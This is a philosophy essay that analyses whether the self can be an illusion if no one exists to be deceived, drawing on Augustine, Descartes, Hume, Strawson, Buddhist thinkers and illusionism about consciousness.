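# Whether the self can be an illusion if there is no one to be deceived

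## The objection that an illusion needs someone to fool

To call the self an illusion is to claim that people seem to themselves to be, or to have inside them, a single someone who has their experiences and starts their actions, and that no such someone exists. Struhl (2020), in *What Kind of an Illusion is the Illusion of Self*, finds arguments for this claim in both early and later Buddhism. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, reported that whenever he looked into what he called himself, he found only perceptions, such as heat or cold, love or hatred. A recent popular version comes from the cognitive scientist Bruce Hood. As Woolfe summarizes it in *The Illusion of the Self*, everyone feels that they have an identity which does their thinking and perceiving, but no such identity exists beyond the feeling.

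People usually reply to the claim that the self is an illusion by asking who has the illusion. In *No Self makes No Sense*, a post on an internet philosophy forum, Andrew4Handel (2020) asks "who is having this illusion?" and adds that perception requires a perceiver and experience an experiencer. Baker makes nearly the same objection in an academic work, *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective*. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who holds that brains produce models of selves and that no selves exist, once wrote that you constantly confuse yourself with the content of such a model. Baker asked, "Who is doing the confusing?" Metzinger's answer is that no one is, but Baker could not make sense of a confusion that no one has.

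### The argument in steps

Behind the question there is an argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. If selfhood is an illusion, there is a false appearance or belief that a self exists.
2. Every false appearance or belief is had by a conscious subject.
3. A conscious subject that is deceived is a self.
4. So if selfhood is an illusion, a self exists.

Premise (1) is the error premise, (2) is the holder premise and (3) is the selfhood premise. The conclusion follows, provided that "deceived" in (3) covers everyone to whom something falsely appears. An oar looks broken where it enters the water, even to a rower who knows it is straight. People wouldn't ordinarily call the rower deceived, but this argument has to count the rower as deceived.

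Line (4) is only a conditional, but it conflicts with the denier's position. If selfhood is an illusion, then no self exists, since that is what the denier means by "illusion." But by (4), it also follows that a self exists. This is a contradiction, so selfhood is not an illusion.

Even if selfhood cannot be an illusion, it doesn't follow that selves exist, because selfhood would also fail to be an illusion if nobody had ever had the impression of being a self. To conclude that a self exists, the objector also needs the fact that people do have this impression. If no self existed, the impression would be false, but some subject would still have it, and that subject would be a self, which contradicts the assumption that there are none.

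Most deniers of the self grant the further fact, as Hood does, but some do not. Schmidt (2021), in *Self-Experience and the Feeling of Being Oneself*, distinguishes sceptics who think that our experience of ourselves is deceptive from those who think that we have no such experience. The argument does not apply to the second group, because they do not claim that there is an illusion.

### Subjects and selves

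In these premises, a subject is whatever has an experience or holds a belief, regardless of what it is or how long it lasts. It could be a human being, a brain, a soul, or something that exists for only a second. "Self" is a much narrower term, meaning a single, lasting inner owner of experiences and author of actions, distinct from the experiences themselves. A person is the human being whom others name, blame and speak to, whether or not that human being has a self.

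All of these differ from the sense of self, which is the experience or conviction of being a self. Someone can have the sense of self even if there are no selves, just as someone can feel watched in an empty house. The philosopher Galen Strawson described this sense in the London Review of Books essay *The Sense of the Self*. He thinks people ordinarily take the self to be a single mental thing that is a subject of experience, has a personality, and is distinct from everything else, including its own thoughts. He considers adding that it acts. He also allows that the best conclusion may be that there is no such thing as the self.

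Two of Strawson's remarks matter for the objection. First, on the ordinary view, a whole human being is also a subject of experience, as are millions of animals, so "subject" and "self" differ in meaning even without a theory of the self. Second, the feeling of lasting through time varies a good deal. Writing in January, Strawson was anxious about a lecture he had to give in March, yet had no sense that the inner someone he then took himself to be would be the one giving it. If he is right about himself, a vivid sense of self need not include the long-term continuity that many philosophers treat as part of what a self is.

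Writers who press the objection often mean less by "self" than the deniers do. In *Brains, Minds, Selves*, Tallis defends an enduring self, but he thinks it is held together by memory, character, skills, knowledge and the recognition of other people, and involves no immaterial spirit. That is close to a person in the sense just given. Baker uses "self", "person" and "genuine subject of experience" for the same thing, and says she does not believe in selves over and above persons. Getting from "someone is deceived" to "a self exists" takes little argument if a self is only a person in this sense. It takes more if a self is a lasting inner owner, and the selfhood premise then has to justify the whole inference.

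It is easy to cover it without noticing. "Of course I exist," writes Williamson, in *The self exists and it is an illusion*, giving the natural first reaction, "and therefore of course this I, which is this self, exists." Here the selfhood premise takes up one relative clause. (Williamson goes on to argue that "I" has more than one meaning, which is a reason to look at that clause again.)

### The believer who was there first

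I suspect the step from subject to self often feels safe to most readers because of how they picture believing. They imagine that a believer exists before the illusion and would exist without it, as a conjuror's audience would exist even if the show were cancelled.

If a believer is related to a belief as an audience is to a trick, then the believer must exist before the belief and independently of it. This assumption, the priority premise, appears nowhere in the numbered steps, but it makes (3) much more believable. A subject that existed before its illusion is distinct from at least that illusion and lasts for at least a while, and those are two of the marks of a self. Without the priority premise, the subject might come into being along with the illusion, or might consist partly of the states that make up the illusion.

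Anyone who asks "Who is having this illusion?" assumes that someone already exists, separate from the illusion, to have it. Tallis does something similar when he argues that a brain could fool us into believing we are selves only by borrowing the capacities of "actual minds (persons, selves)". On that view, the deception needs a self from the start. By equating minds with selves in the brackets, Tallis combines the premise that an illusion needs someone to have it with the premise that this someone is a self.

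Jennings, in *Practical Realism about the Self*, comes nearest to stating the priority premise. Jennings argues that everyday life commits us to the existence of beliefs, and more fundamentally to the existence of those who hold them, "persons or selves". A pedestrian at a crossing relies on the driver's belief that someone is in the road, but still hesitates because the driver decides what to do about it. But even if our commitment to selves is more fundamental than our commitment to beliefs, it takes a further argument to show that selves themselves are prior to beliefs. The priority premise, even if true, also wouldn't settle whether the holder is something inner, since a human being too exists before most of her beliefs.

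### Three things to deny

"There is no self" can express at least three denials, and they leave very different things standing.

- The denial of selves: no lasting inner owner of experiences exists.
- The denial of subjects: experiences and beliefs occur, but nothing has them.
- The denial of persons: the human beings whom we name, blame and speak to are not among the things that really exist.

Eliminativism about the self is the view that no selves exist, and its strongest form adds that no subjects or persons exist either. Many eliminativists don't go that far. Thomas Nagel's *The I in Me*, in the London Review of Books, describes philosophers who think that the idea of an inner self comes from misunderstanding the word "I". They hold that the word refers to the human being who says it, and that this publicly observable human being is the subject of all the experiences. These philosophers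 still accept that subjects and persons exist, though they deny that selves do. According to *Losing Ourselves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Jay Garfield says that we never were or had selves and advises us to lose the sense of having them, which makes most sense if someone still exists to follow the advice.

Denying that there are subjects is more drastic than denying that there are selves. A self would own experiences, and whatever has experiences is a subject, so without subjects there are no selves. But there could be subjects without selves. A philosopher could also deny that there are persons while accepting subjects. She might hold that only brief subjects exist, each lasting a moment, and that the long-lived human being called by one name is a convenient way of grouping them.

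Baker notes that if Metzinger means by "a self" only an internal, nonphysical object, almost everyone agrees with him that no selves exist. But she takes him to make the broader claim that nothing in the world is a genuine subject of experience and that persons are only an appearance. She asks who is confused in response to this broader claim.

### Augustine and Descartes

The idea that a mistake proves the existence of whoever makes it is about sixteen hundred years old. In *The City of God*, Augustine answered the Academics, sceptics who met every claim to certainty with "What if you are deceived?" He replied, "if I am deceived, I am", since someone who does not exist cannot be deceived. He concluded that he could not be deceived in believing that he existed, because he would have to exist to be deceived. The modern objection likewise holds that if belief in the self is a mistake, there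 must be a self who makes it.

Augustine was careful about how much he claimed. In a passage of *On the Trinity*, which Spade translates in *Some Passages from Augustine*, he considers a sleeper who takes dreams for waking life and a madman who takes himself for sane. Either may be wrong about nearly everything he sees, but each is alive, so Augustine defends only "I know I am alive", not "I know I am awake". Spade also includes an exchange from the *Soliloquies* in which Augustine tells Reason that he knows he exists and knows he thinks. When Reason asks whether he feels that he is simple or multiple, he answers, "I don't know." He therefore leaves open whether he is single, which is part of what makes something a self.

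René Descartes made the argument famous in the second of his *Meditations* (1641). He imagines a supremely powerful deceiver who tricks him about the sky, the earth and his own body. He argues that even this deceiver cannot make him nothing so long as he thinks that he is something. He concludes that "I am, I exist" is true whenever he says or thinks it.

Straight after establishing that he exists, Descartes admits that he does not yet understand well enough what this "I" is, and he warns himself against carelessly mistaking something else for it. When he concludes that he is "a thinking thing", he adds that he is certain of existing only for as long as he is thinking, and that he might cease to exist if he stopped. He also leaves open whether the body, which he has supposed not to exist, is the same thing as the "I" he knows.

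In a 1640 letter, written after he went to the town library to read Augustine's passage, Descartes explained that he used the argument to show that the thinking "I" is an immaterial substance. The deceiver alone does not establish this. Augustine and Descartes both argue from being deceived to existing, which proves there is a subject for as long as the deception lasts. Neither passage by itself shows that this subject is a lasting inner owner.

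### What Ann's mistake requires

Ann is convinced that an unchanging inner owner has all her thoughts. She believes the same owner had them when she was six and will have them when she is eighty. Suppose she is wrong. What must exist for her conviction to be false?

For the self to be an illusion, there must be a conviction that an unchanging inner owner exists, and that conviction must be false. People disagree about whether anything else is required. Many would add a subject, because they think a conviction must be held by someone. The obvious candidate is Ann herself, the woman with a name and an address who says she has an inner owner. Another candidate is a subject that lasts only as long as the conviction does.

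The objector must also show that whatever holds the conviction is the unchanging inner owner. Ann could not then be wrong, because holding her conviction would make it true. Augustine and Descartes gave the best-known example of such a belief, "I exist". But many beliefs about oneself can be false even though someone has to exist to hold them, as when Ann wrongly believes that she is the tallest woman in town. So the objector must explain why believing in an unchanging inner owner makes that belief true, as believing "I exist" does.

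Deniers have replied to each premise. Some dispute the error premise. They think the illusion is only a misrepresentation, and that a state in Ann might misrepresent things whether or not anyone is taken in, just as a map can put a river in the wrong place. Others reject the holder premise. Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German physicist and aphorist, complained that Descartes was entitled to "there is thinking" but not to "I think", and Metzinger holds that the illusion is no one's. The philosophers Nagel describes can accept both premises and reject the selfhood premise, since they think the one deceived is Ann, a human being. A reply to the priority premise is that a believer and a belief can come into existence together.

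Which replies are available depends on what a philosopher denies. Someone who denies only selves can say that Ann is the one deceived. Someone who denies that there are any subjects must instead dispute the error premise or the holder premise, because that view leaves no subject to deceive. Someone who denies persons but accepts brief subjects can grant that every illusion has a holder, as long as the holder is not Ann.

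## What kind of mistake the self is said to be, and whether it takes consciousness to make it

Anyone who calls the self an illusion seems committed to the error premise, that there is a false appearance or belief that a self exists. But appearances differ from beliefs, and people who deny the self have had several kinds of mistake in mind. Some require someone who holds a false belief, others require only someone to whom things appear other than they are, and a few may require no one.

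### Mistakes with and without a believer

A fuel gauge stuck at full misrepresents a tank that isn't full, even if nobody is looking at it. In this sense, a state misrepresents things if it presents them as they are not, whether or not it fools anyone. A thing can even misrepresent itself. Schmidt points out that a robot vacuum cleaner tracks its own location so that it can turn before it hits a chair. If its wheels slipped on a rug, it might register the wrong location. Nobody would have to believe this, and few people would suppose that the machine felt anything.

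A false belief seems to need a believer. If a tourist thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the mistake is hers. A delusion is a false belief that persists despite evidence against it. In the Capgras delusion, for example, a patient believes that an impostor has replaced her husband, and she keeps believing it when told that the man has her husband's face and voice. So a delusion also needs a believer, who must exist long enough to hear the evidence and reject it.

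Perceptual illusions can occur without a false belief. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length have fins at their ends, and the line whose fins spread outwards looks longer than the line whose fins fold back. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. In a hallucination, there is no real object to misperceive. A woman falling asleep in an empty house may hear a voice call her name, and she may know that nobody spoke.

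So a denier could say that the self is like the Müller-Lyer illusion, and that it still seems to be there although he has stopped believing in it. This doesn't answer the objection, because the lines still look unequal to the woman with the ruler, and the objector therefore counts her as deceived, like the rower with the oar. Perceptual illusions show that a false appearance can exist without anyone believing it, but they don't show that it can exist without a subject.

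### Illusion or delusion

Buddhist philosophers generally hold that there is no self and that argument alone will not rid people of the conviction that there is one. In an early text, a monk named Khemaka finds no self in his body or mind but still cannot shake off the thought "I am". Modern interpreters disagree about what kind of mistake could be so hard to correct.

Albahari (2014), in *Insight Knowledge of No Self in Buddhism*, imagines a philosopher called Mary Analogue who knows every theoretical reason for thinking that there is no self. Mary goes on stage to defend that view, sees a hall full of famous philosophers and falters with fright. Albahari proposes that Mary has two contradictory beliefs. Her reflective belief is that there is no self. Her action-based belief, which shows in her emotions and behaviour, is that she is a self. Similarly, someone with a phobia of feathers may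 know that they are harmless and still treat them as dangerous.

In a 2006 book, Albahari argued that the self is an illusion and not a delusion. She defined an illusion broadly, as something that appears to a person to exist in a way it does not. The appearance need not come through the senses. Someone walking home at midnight can have a strong sense of danger without seeing or hearing anything threatening. Albahari granted that people cannot have the sense of self without believing it, which makes it resemble a delusion. But she thought delusions involve some malfunction, and almost everybody has the sense of self. By 2014 she had partly changed her mind, and held that people have both an illusion of self and a delusion that what the illusion presents is real.

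The philosopher Antoine Panaïoti thinks Buddhism diagnoses a delusion and nothing else. The conviction of being a self resists reasoning, and it does harm by making people selfish, proud, jealous and afraid of death. The Müller-Lyer illusion does no such harm. On Panaïoti's account, delusions are stories people tell about themselves to make sense of certain experiences. People notice that they remember their own pasts and that their experiences are connected, and they explain this by supposing that all of it belongs to a single lasting owner. Panaïoti answers the point about malfunction by saying that a delusion can be very normal. Most people could have it, and it could still make their thinking and feeling go wrong.

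Panaïoti also thinks that once there is a delusion of self, a separate illusion adds nothing. That depends on whether there would still seem to be a self to someone who no longer believed in one. The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to people who know they are equal. But Albahari herself held in 2014 that the illusion and the delusion of self disappear together, because the same psychological processes produce both. If so, it is hard to see what evidence could tell the two apart, and Panaïoti's simpler account looks better.

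This account also helps the objector most, because a delusion of this sort needs a believer with memories, emotions and a life story, and nobody would attribute those to a fuel gauge. But Mary, who has all three, is a human being, and the objector still has to show that a deluded human being is a self.

### Whether the self appears in experience at all

Struhl uses "illusion" in three senses and thinks the self is an illusion in all of them. One sense comes from Sigmund Freud, who called a belief an illusion when people hold it largely because they wish it were true. Here the wish is to go on existing after death. Freud allowed that such a belief might turn out to be true, so a person who calls the self an illusion only in Freud's sense has not denied that selves exist, and the error premise does not apply to her. Siderits (2021), in *Born Believers?*, doubts that the wish could produce the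 belief, because nobody would feel that death threatened her happiness unless she already saw the events of this life as her own. The wish therefore presupposes the belief, though it may explain why people cling to it.

Struhl also calls the self a cognitive illusion, meaning a false belief so interwoven with people's thinking that it returns after they have accepted the arguments against it. He attributes this partly to grammar. Because "I think" has a subject and a verb, people suppose that there is an I separate from the thinking, although nobody supposes that the "it" in "it is raining" is something separate from the rain. In a related explanation, *Lit From Within* proposes that the special way people know about themselves in first-person thought makes the self seem to lie outside the ordinary world.

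Struhl thinks an illusion in experience itself, the "I" sense, underlies this belief. It includes the feeling of being located inside one's head and the feeling that one's thoughts are one's own. He compares it to the Kanizsa square, a figure made of four black shapes arranged so that a white square seems to lie between them. A viewer who looks closely at the gaps finds no edges, but sees the square again when she leans back. Similarly, he suggests, a practised meditator can see through the self for a time, but the sense of self returns, even to the fully enlightened.

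Siderits agrees with Struhl that there is no self, but he finds nothing in experience that corresponds to the white square. Suppose a shopper says "I want that mango" and explains that it reminds her of the first one she ever tasted. Her words suggest that one lasting owner had both experiences. But she could instead say that the sight of the mango has triggered a memory, that the memory comes from an earlier taste in the series of mental events associated with this brain and body, and that the memory has caused a desire. This is long-winded, but Siderits thinks it leaves out nothing about how the episode feels. He attributes the impression of a single owner to the habit of saying "I".

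Siderits therefore treats what Struhl calls the "I" sense as a bundle of habits of thinking and feeling. If somebody else buys the mango and eats it with delight, the first shopper feels jealous, and in feeling jealous she takes it for granted that her own pleasure matters more. Each bout of jealousy strengthens the habit. This is why the treatment Siderits finds in Buddhist texts is practice in taking pleasure in other people's good fortune. Losing the "I" sense would change how a person responds to the world but not how the world looks to her.

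Siderits also doubts the comparison because the two illusions probably have different origins. The Kanizsa square depends on how the visual system detects edges, and much of the machinery is in the retina, so it's easy to believe that people inherit it. The sense of self has to tie together experiences at one time and over many years, and supply both an experiencer and an agent. A single inherited feature of the brain is unlikely to do all this. Children also seem to attribute thoughts and feelings to other people before they attribute them to themselves, typically from about the age of four. Siderits concludes that people probably learn the "I" sense from their cultures, and that this makes it less likely to be an appearance like the white square. The argument is suggestive at best, since people might also learn to experience things in a certain way.

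The persistence of the sense of self doesn't settle the matter either. Struhl takes an illusion to lie in experience if it survives the knowledge that it is an illusion. But Siderits uses the case of a passenger on a train standing in a station to show that information can dispel what looks like a perceptual illusion. The train opposite seems to pull away, but when she feels her own train moving, the other no longer seems to move. Mary's stage fright is the opposite case, because it survives everything she knows but is not a matter of how anything looks.

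Vaidya (2021), in *Is the Self Really That Kind of Illusion?*, goes further than Siderits and denies that there is any illusion of self. He adopts a classical Indian account on which an illusion occurs when something real appears to a subject as other than it is, as when a walker mistakes a rope for a snake. He asks when anyone has ever experienced a permanent self the way the walker experiences a snake. To experience her own permanence, he argues, a person would have to monitor herself all the time, and she doesn't. Garfield (2020), in *What Does No-Self Really Mean?*, also starts from the traditional Indian analysis but finds the self illusion "deep and irresistible".

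That argument sets too strict a requirement, because an experience can present a thing as lasting without itself lasting as long. A mountain can look ancient to somebody who has seen it for a minute. Vaidya has a better argument, based on what people see when an illusion stops. He recalls that the Buddhist scholar John Dunne once showed an audience how to make a Kanizsa triangle disappear. They repeated "pac-man" to themselves until they saw three pac-men instead. Similarly, the walker who stops seeing a snake sees a rope. A meditator who loses the illusion of a self presumably sees a stream of changing mental states, but Hume claimed to see that as soon as he looked. If Hume was right, the self never appeared in place of the stream.

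Struhl could answer that the "I" sense is more like the midnight walker's sense of danger than like a triangle. But then the sense of self may not differ from a conviction that comes with strong feelings, which is roughly what Siderits and Panaïoti say it is.

Vaidya also presses the objection, asking who the illusion of self is an illusion for. He defines an illusion as something that appears to a subject, so on his account there must be a subject. Someone who denies that subjects exist can avoid this by calling the self a misrepresentation instead of an illusion. Vaidya also claims that a person who stops seeing a self has learned something, and so must have existed both before and after the change. He concludes that some sort of self exists, but he describes it as a changing phase of a person that lasts longer than a moment and less than forever, which is very different from the unchanging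 owner Ann believes in.

### Why "hallucination" is the wrong word

Some philosophers think that nothing real lies behind the appearance of a self, as nothing real lies behind the voice in the empty house. Schmidt calls this the hallucination model and treats Metzinger as its main defender. (It differs from Tom McClelland's proposal that there is a real self, a material one, which people misperceive as immaterial.)

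Schmidt objects that only states resembling perception can be hallucinations. The voice in the empty house could have been real, and other people could have checked. The feeling of being someone does not seem to reveal anything that people could see, hear or touch, so it cannot fail such a check as a hallucination does. There also aren't accurate and inaccurate feelings of being someone, as there are real and hallucinated voices. Schmidt suspects that it may not even make sense here to distinguish how things seem from how they are.

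His objection applies equally to perceptual illusions in the strict sense. A ruler can show that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal, but no similar test can check the feeling of being someone. The objection doesn't apply to false beliefs or delusions, however. If Ann believes that the owner of her present thoughts also owned her thoughts when she was six, her belief is about her past and can be false however she feels now. The same is true of a misrepresentation, provided that the state presents something as specific as a lasting owner. So Schmidt's suspicion is plausible for a bare feeling of being someone, but much less plausible for the sort of self that most deniers reject.

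### Whether the mistake has to be conscious

According to the holder premise, only *conscious* subjects have false appearances or beliefs. For beliefs, this can't mean that the subject must be aware of the belief whenever she has it. Ann still believes in her inner owner during dreamless sleep, and Mary's action-based belief conflicts with everything she consciously thinks about the self. At most, a believer has to be the kind of thing that is sometimes conscious.

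The requirement looks much stronger for appearances. The American philosopher John Searle held that consciousness, unlike most things, cannot merely appear to exist, because in its case the appearance is the reality. A rope can look like a snake without being one, but if it seems to Ann that she is having a vivid experience of pain, it is hard to see what more it would take for the experience to be real. Galen Strawson similarly argues that an illusion of having experiences would already be an experience. He calls the denial of conscious experience "the Great Silliness", and Siderits mentions in a footnote that Strawson has listed him among the deniers.

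If Searle and Strawson are right, then wherever there is an appearance of a self, there is consciousness. This would support only part of the holder premise. The objector also needs to show that consciousness always belongs to a subject.

Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, denies that there is any phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality that experiences seem to have, such as what it is like to smell coffee. He compares phenomenal consciousness to psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. If someone seemed to have this power, scientists could add a new force to physics, try to explain the power by known forces, or conclude that it is a trick and find out how the trick works. Frankish recommends the third approach for phenomenal consciousness and calls this position illusionism. On his view, people do have sensory states with complicated physical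 properties and effects, but introspection gives only a partial view of these states and misrepresents them as having simple felt qualities.

Many physicalists hold the weaker view that felt qualities are real but lack some of the mysterious features people ascribe to them, such as being private and impossible to describe. Of the two views, only the strong one threatens the holder premise, because it implies that no subject is conscious in the sense Searle and Strawson mean.

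Frankish says it would be self-defeating to explain the false appearance by saying that it *feels* to people as if they had felt experiences, because that would bring back the thing he denies. He needs to explain how things can seem a certain way without any feeling, and he describes two possibilities. Introspection might directly dispose people to judge that their experiences have felt qualities. Or it might first produce a representation of their sensory states that has no felt quality itself, and people might base these judgments on that. Daniel Dennett, the best-known illusionist, has an account of the first sort. *Is the Mind a Magic Trick?* (Chaturvedi 2023) explains that, in Dennett's view, a person who reports a red stripe in her experience is convinced of it by her ability to describe it, her willingness to make assertions about it and her emotional reactions, rather than by first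 observing an inner red stripe.

An illusionist still has to explain why consciousness seems so real and vivid if there is none, which Frankish calls the illusion problem. It replaces the "hard problem" of how felt experience could arise from a physical brain. Frankish accepts that illusionists have to solve it, but he does not offer a full solution. François Kammerer, another illusionist, thinks one part is especially hard to explain: people easily accept that the Müller-Lyer lines only look unequal, yet they can barely make sense of the idea that consciousness only seems to exist. Roughly, he argues that people are built to think of any appearance as something felt, so the appearance of a feeling already strikes them as a feeling. On that account, Searle's principle would seem obvious even if it were false.

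Neither side has refuted the other. Searle and Strawson take an appearance to be something felt, which illusionists deny. But until somebody solves the illusion problem, illusionists are asking people to doubt something that seems as certain as anything does, with only the promise of an explanation. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, is an illusionist but rejects the physicalism that Frankish combines with illusionism. He objects that combining them leaves people's judgments about consciousness without any rational basis.

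Even if illusionism is true, it supports the denial of subjects less than one might expect. In an online exchange, *Phenomenal Consciousness*, a defender of illusionism compares it to a psychological explanation of why people believe in ghosts. That explanation requires people who believe in ghosts, but no ghosts. Frankish likewise still speaks of creatures that represent their own experiences to themselves, and he will call them conscious if the word implies nothing about felt qualities. Garfield insists that we can deny that we are selves without denying that we exist, and according to Chaturvedi he is also an illusionist about consciousness. Together, these views imply that whoever makes the mistake exists but is neither a self nor phenomenally conscious.

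Chaturvedi attributes a more thorough version to Vasubandhu, a Buddhist philosopher of the fourth or fifth century, and his later commentator Sthiramati, arguing that both were illusionists about phenomenal consciousness. They traced the appearance of mental states, and of an inner self that has them, to a single process with an unconscious basis, in which inner speech leads the mind to pick things out and classify them. If they were right, the self that seems to have the illusion is part of the illusion.

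### What remains of the error premise

The objector needs "false appearance" to mean the same thing in the error premise and the holder premise. If it means any misrepresentation, the error premise is safe, because everyone who says that selfhood is an illusion, except in Freud's sense, thinks that something presents a self where there is none. But the holder premise is then false, because the fuel gauge in the garage can misrepresent without being a conscious subject or having one look at it. If a false appearance is something felt, the holder premise is much more plausible, but the error premise is open to doubt. Frankish thinks that no appearance has a felt quality, and Siderits thinks that no felt quality is distinctive of being a self. Both can still say that people falsely *believe* in selves.

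Someone who denies the self and says the illusion is only a misrepresentation has to explain why it matters to anyone. A map with a misplaced river misleads nobody if nobody reads it. If a state of Ann's brain represented an unchanging owner but had no effect on what she thought, feared or planned, it would not be the illusion that Hood and the Buddhists describe. If the state does affect all these things, it starts to look like one of Ann's beliefs.

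A denier who says that the self falsely appears in experience can easily explain why arguments don't remove the appearance. But she also has to say what the appearance is like, which Siderits and Vaidya have made difficult, and either accept an experiencer or explain how an appearance can occur without one.

In the version that holds up best, the mistake is a false belief, or a delusion if Panaïoti is right about how stubborn and harmful it is. This version doesn't require a solution to the illusion problem, or anything in experience like the Kanizsa square. Philosophers who accept it must grant that Ann's false belief has a believer, unless they can show that there are beliefs nobody holds.

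## Whether every experience must belong to someone

According to the holder premise, every false appearance and every false belief belongs to a conscious subject. The best case for this starts with experiences, because it is hard even to describe a pain without mentioning whoever feels it. Galen Strawson thinks this difficulty comes from the nature of pain, not just from how we describe it.

### Strawson's argument

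In *What is the relation between an experience, the subject of the experience*, Strawson defends what he calls the Subject thesis, the claim that there cannot be an experience without a subject. He argues that whatever an experience is like, it is like that *for* someone or something. It is hard to see how a taste that was like something for nobody and nothing would differ from a taste that never occurred.

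He borrows a comparison from the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, who wrote that an experiencing involves a subject "as intimately as a branch-bending involves a branch". The bending can't exist without the branch, because it is only something the branch does. Similarly, a toothache is only someone being in pain.

Strawson also asks us to suppose that intense pain could occur without a subject, though he thinks this is impossible. There would then be no point in stopping the pain, because no one would be suffering. If you told a nurse that there was agony in room four but that no person or animal there was in agony, she would have no reason to fetch morphine and might reasonably wonder what you meant.

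This argument assumes that pain matters only because it is bad for whoever feels it. An opponent could answer that agony is bad because of how it feels, and that there is reason to stop it whether or not it belongs to anyone. Strawson would ask how it could feel like anything if nothing felt it, which repeats his original argument. So the pain argument makes the thesis vivid but gives it little independent support.

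Strawson applies the term "subject of experience" even to a mouse, though some might find it too grand. He says that a mouse's experience has two sides, what the mouse experiences and the experiencing of it, and that he needs no more than this to use the term. In *Self-awareness* (2022), he extends the point to sea snails, arguing that if there is anything it is like to be a sea snail, there is a subject there too.

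### How little the thesis claims

The Subject thesis is hard to deny partly because Strawson requires so little of a subject. A subject could last two seconds or forever, and it need not be simple or immaterial. Strawson is a materialist and thinks human subjects consist of activity in the brain.

The subject need not even be anything beyond the experience itself. In *Radical self-awareness*, Strawson asks the reader to imagine that the neural activity making up her present experience is the only thing in the universe. By hypothesis the experience still exists, so on his view a subject exists too, although there is no body, past or soul that could be that subject.

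He accepts that if the existence of an experience is enough to prove that there is a subject, then the word "subject" can mean no more than the existence of an experience guarantees. In *Self-awareness* he adds that even Buddhists who think that only momentary events exist can accept subjects of this kind. An objector can therefore use the Subject thesis to defend the holder premise, but it doesn't help her show that the subject is a self.

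### What Hume failed to find

In *Of personal identity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume wrote, "I never can catch myself at any time without a perception", and added that he could observe only the perception. He concluded that people are only bundles of perceptions, which follow one another very quickly and are always changing. He conceded that others might find something simple and continuous in themselves, but he was certain that there was no such thing in him.

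Hume was looking for something much like Ann's unchanging owner. He reasoned that the idea of a self would have to come from an impression that stayed the same throughout a person's life, because that is how people suppose the self to exist. But no impression lasts, since pain gives way to pleasure and grief to joy. Hume could have failed to find this lasting self even if each of his perceptions had a subject of its own. Strawson reads him in roughly this way. According to a review of one of Strawson's books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he takes Hume to deny only that we encounter a self that appears independent of the experience we are having.

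According to *Hume on Finding an Impression of the Self*, the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm argued that Hume commits himself to a subject of experience by reporting that he finds no impression of a self. This is the "Who is having the illusion?" objection applied to a failed search for the self, and it works only if Hume's report could not be stated without "I".

Howell (2010), in *Subjectivity and the Elusiveness of the Self*, develops a different reply, adapted from Shoemaker, that the self and ordinary objects are equally easy or hard to find. Hume argued about ordinary objects as he argued about the self. He said that a substance perceived with our eyes would have to be a colour, and one perceived with our ears a sound, but no substance is a colour or a sound. By this standard, nobody has ever found a table, only brownness and hardness. If we relax the standard and say that people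 find tables by perceiving their colour and hardness, then it seems that Hume found himself whenever he came across his own heat or cold, love or hatred, as Chisholm concluded.

Howell himself thinks the self is harder to find, because perceiving a property of a thing does not always reveal the thing. Someone who plays a record of a Brahms concerto hears a property of the record but doesn't seem to perceive the record itself. She can't see the record's roundness, though, without seeing the record. Howell argues that experiences are more like the music than the roundness. Seeing a red apple directs a person's attention to the apple, and someone who wants to know whether she believes it is raining looks out of the window. Her experiences and beliefs belong to her, but having them doesn't make her aware of herself.

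Howell assumes that there is a self and that experiences are properties of it, so his explanation cannot prove that there is one. But it does weaken the inference from Hume's report, because if people would fail to find a self whether or not they had one, their failure is poor evidence that they have none. Their failure counts only against a self that would show up as a separate item in experience.

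Howell's examples also correct Shoemaker's claim that it hardly makes sense to perceive the bendings of branches but never the branches. A walker in the dark can hear a branch creak as it bends without perceiving the branch itself. There still has to be a branch, so a thing can be necessary for what someone perceives even if she doesn't perceive that thing.

### Experiences without owners

Just before he reports his search, Hume gives an argument that threatens the holder premise more directly. He says our perceptions are all different and separable, so they can exist separately and "have no need of any thing to support their existence". On this view, known as the no-ownership view, an experience such as a pain could occur without belonging to anyone or anything.

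Someone who holds this view can still think that pains depend on brains. *Hume's Appendix Problem and Associative Connections* explains that Hume believed experiments had proved that perceptions depend on the brain, although each could in principle have existed without it. He could therefore consider the brain the cause of a pain without considering it the pain's owner.

The weak step in Hume's argument is inferring that things can exist separately because we can consider them separately. We can think about how sharp a bend is without thinking about any particular piece of wood, but a bend can't exist without something bent. Hume's argument works for pains only if, unlike bends, they can exist without something that has them, which Strawson denies.

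Even a pain that existed alone might have a subject. Strawson imagines isolated neural activity that has no connection with other experiences or with a lasting soul, and he still finds a subject in it. To refute him, Hume would need a pain that nobody and nothing felt, and separating one perception from all the others does not provide one.

Hume became dissatisfied with his own account. In the *Appendix*, published with the last volume of the *Treatise*, he wrote that he had found no very considerable mistakes in the earlier volumes "except on one article", personal identity. He could not explain what unites perceptions if each is a distinct existence and the mind never perceives any real connection between them.

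The no-ownership view faces a similar problem. If Ann and her neighbour have exactly similar toothaches, there are two toothaches, and the natural explanation is that Ann has one and her neighbour has the other. A philosopher who denies that experiences have owners has to distinguish the toothaches in some other way, perhaps by the brains that cause them or the memories they leave. If that is possible, as it may well be, the need to sort experiences into separate lives does not prove that they have owners. The case for the holder premise then still rests on what it is for something to be felt.

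### Zahavi's minimal self

The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi works in phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear in experience. He thinks that each experience is present to the person having it in a way it is present to nobody else, and that Hume overlooked this because it is never one item among others. In *The Experiential Self*, Zahavi (2011) describes someone who sees a green apple, then sees a yellow lemon, and then remembers the lemon. By the end, both the fruit and the kind of experience have changed, but her seeing the apple differs less radically from her remembering the lemon than her experience differs from a stranger's.

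Zahavi calls this first-personal givenness, or "for-me-ness", and identifies it with a minimal self. On his account, the minimal self is the subjectivity that all experiences share, not an owner that exists apart from them or a bundle of them. He says that people do not own their experiences as they own their trousers, and that for-me-ness is not a quality like scarlet or sour.

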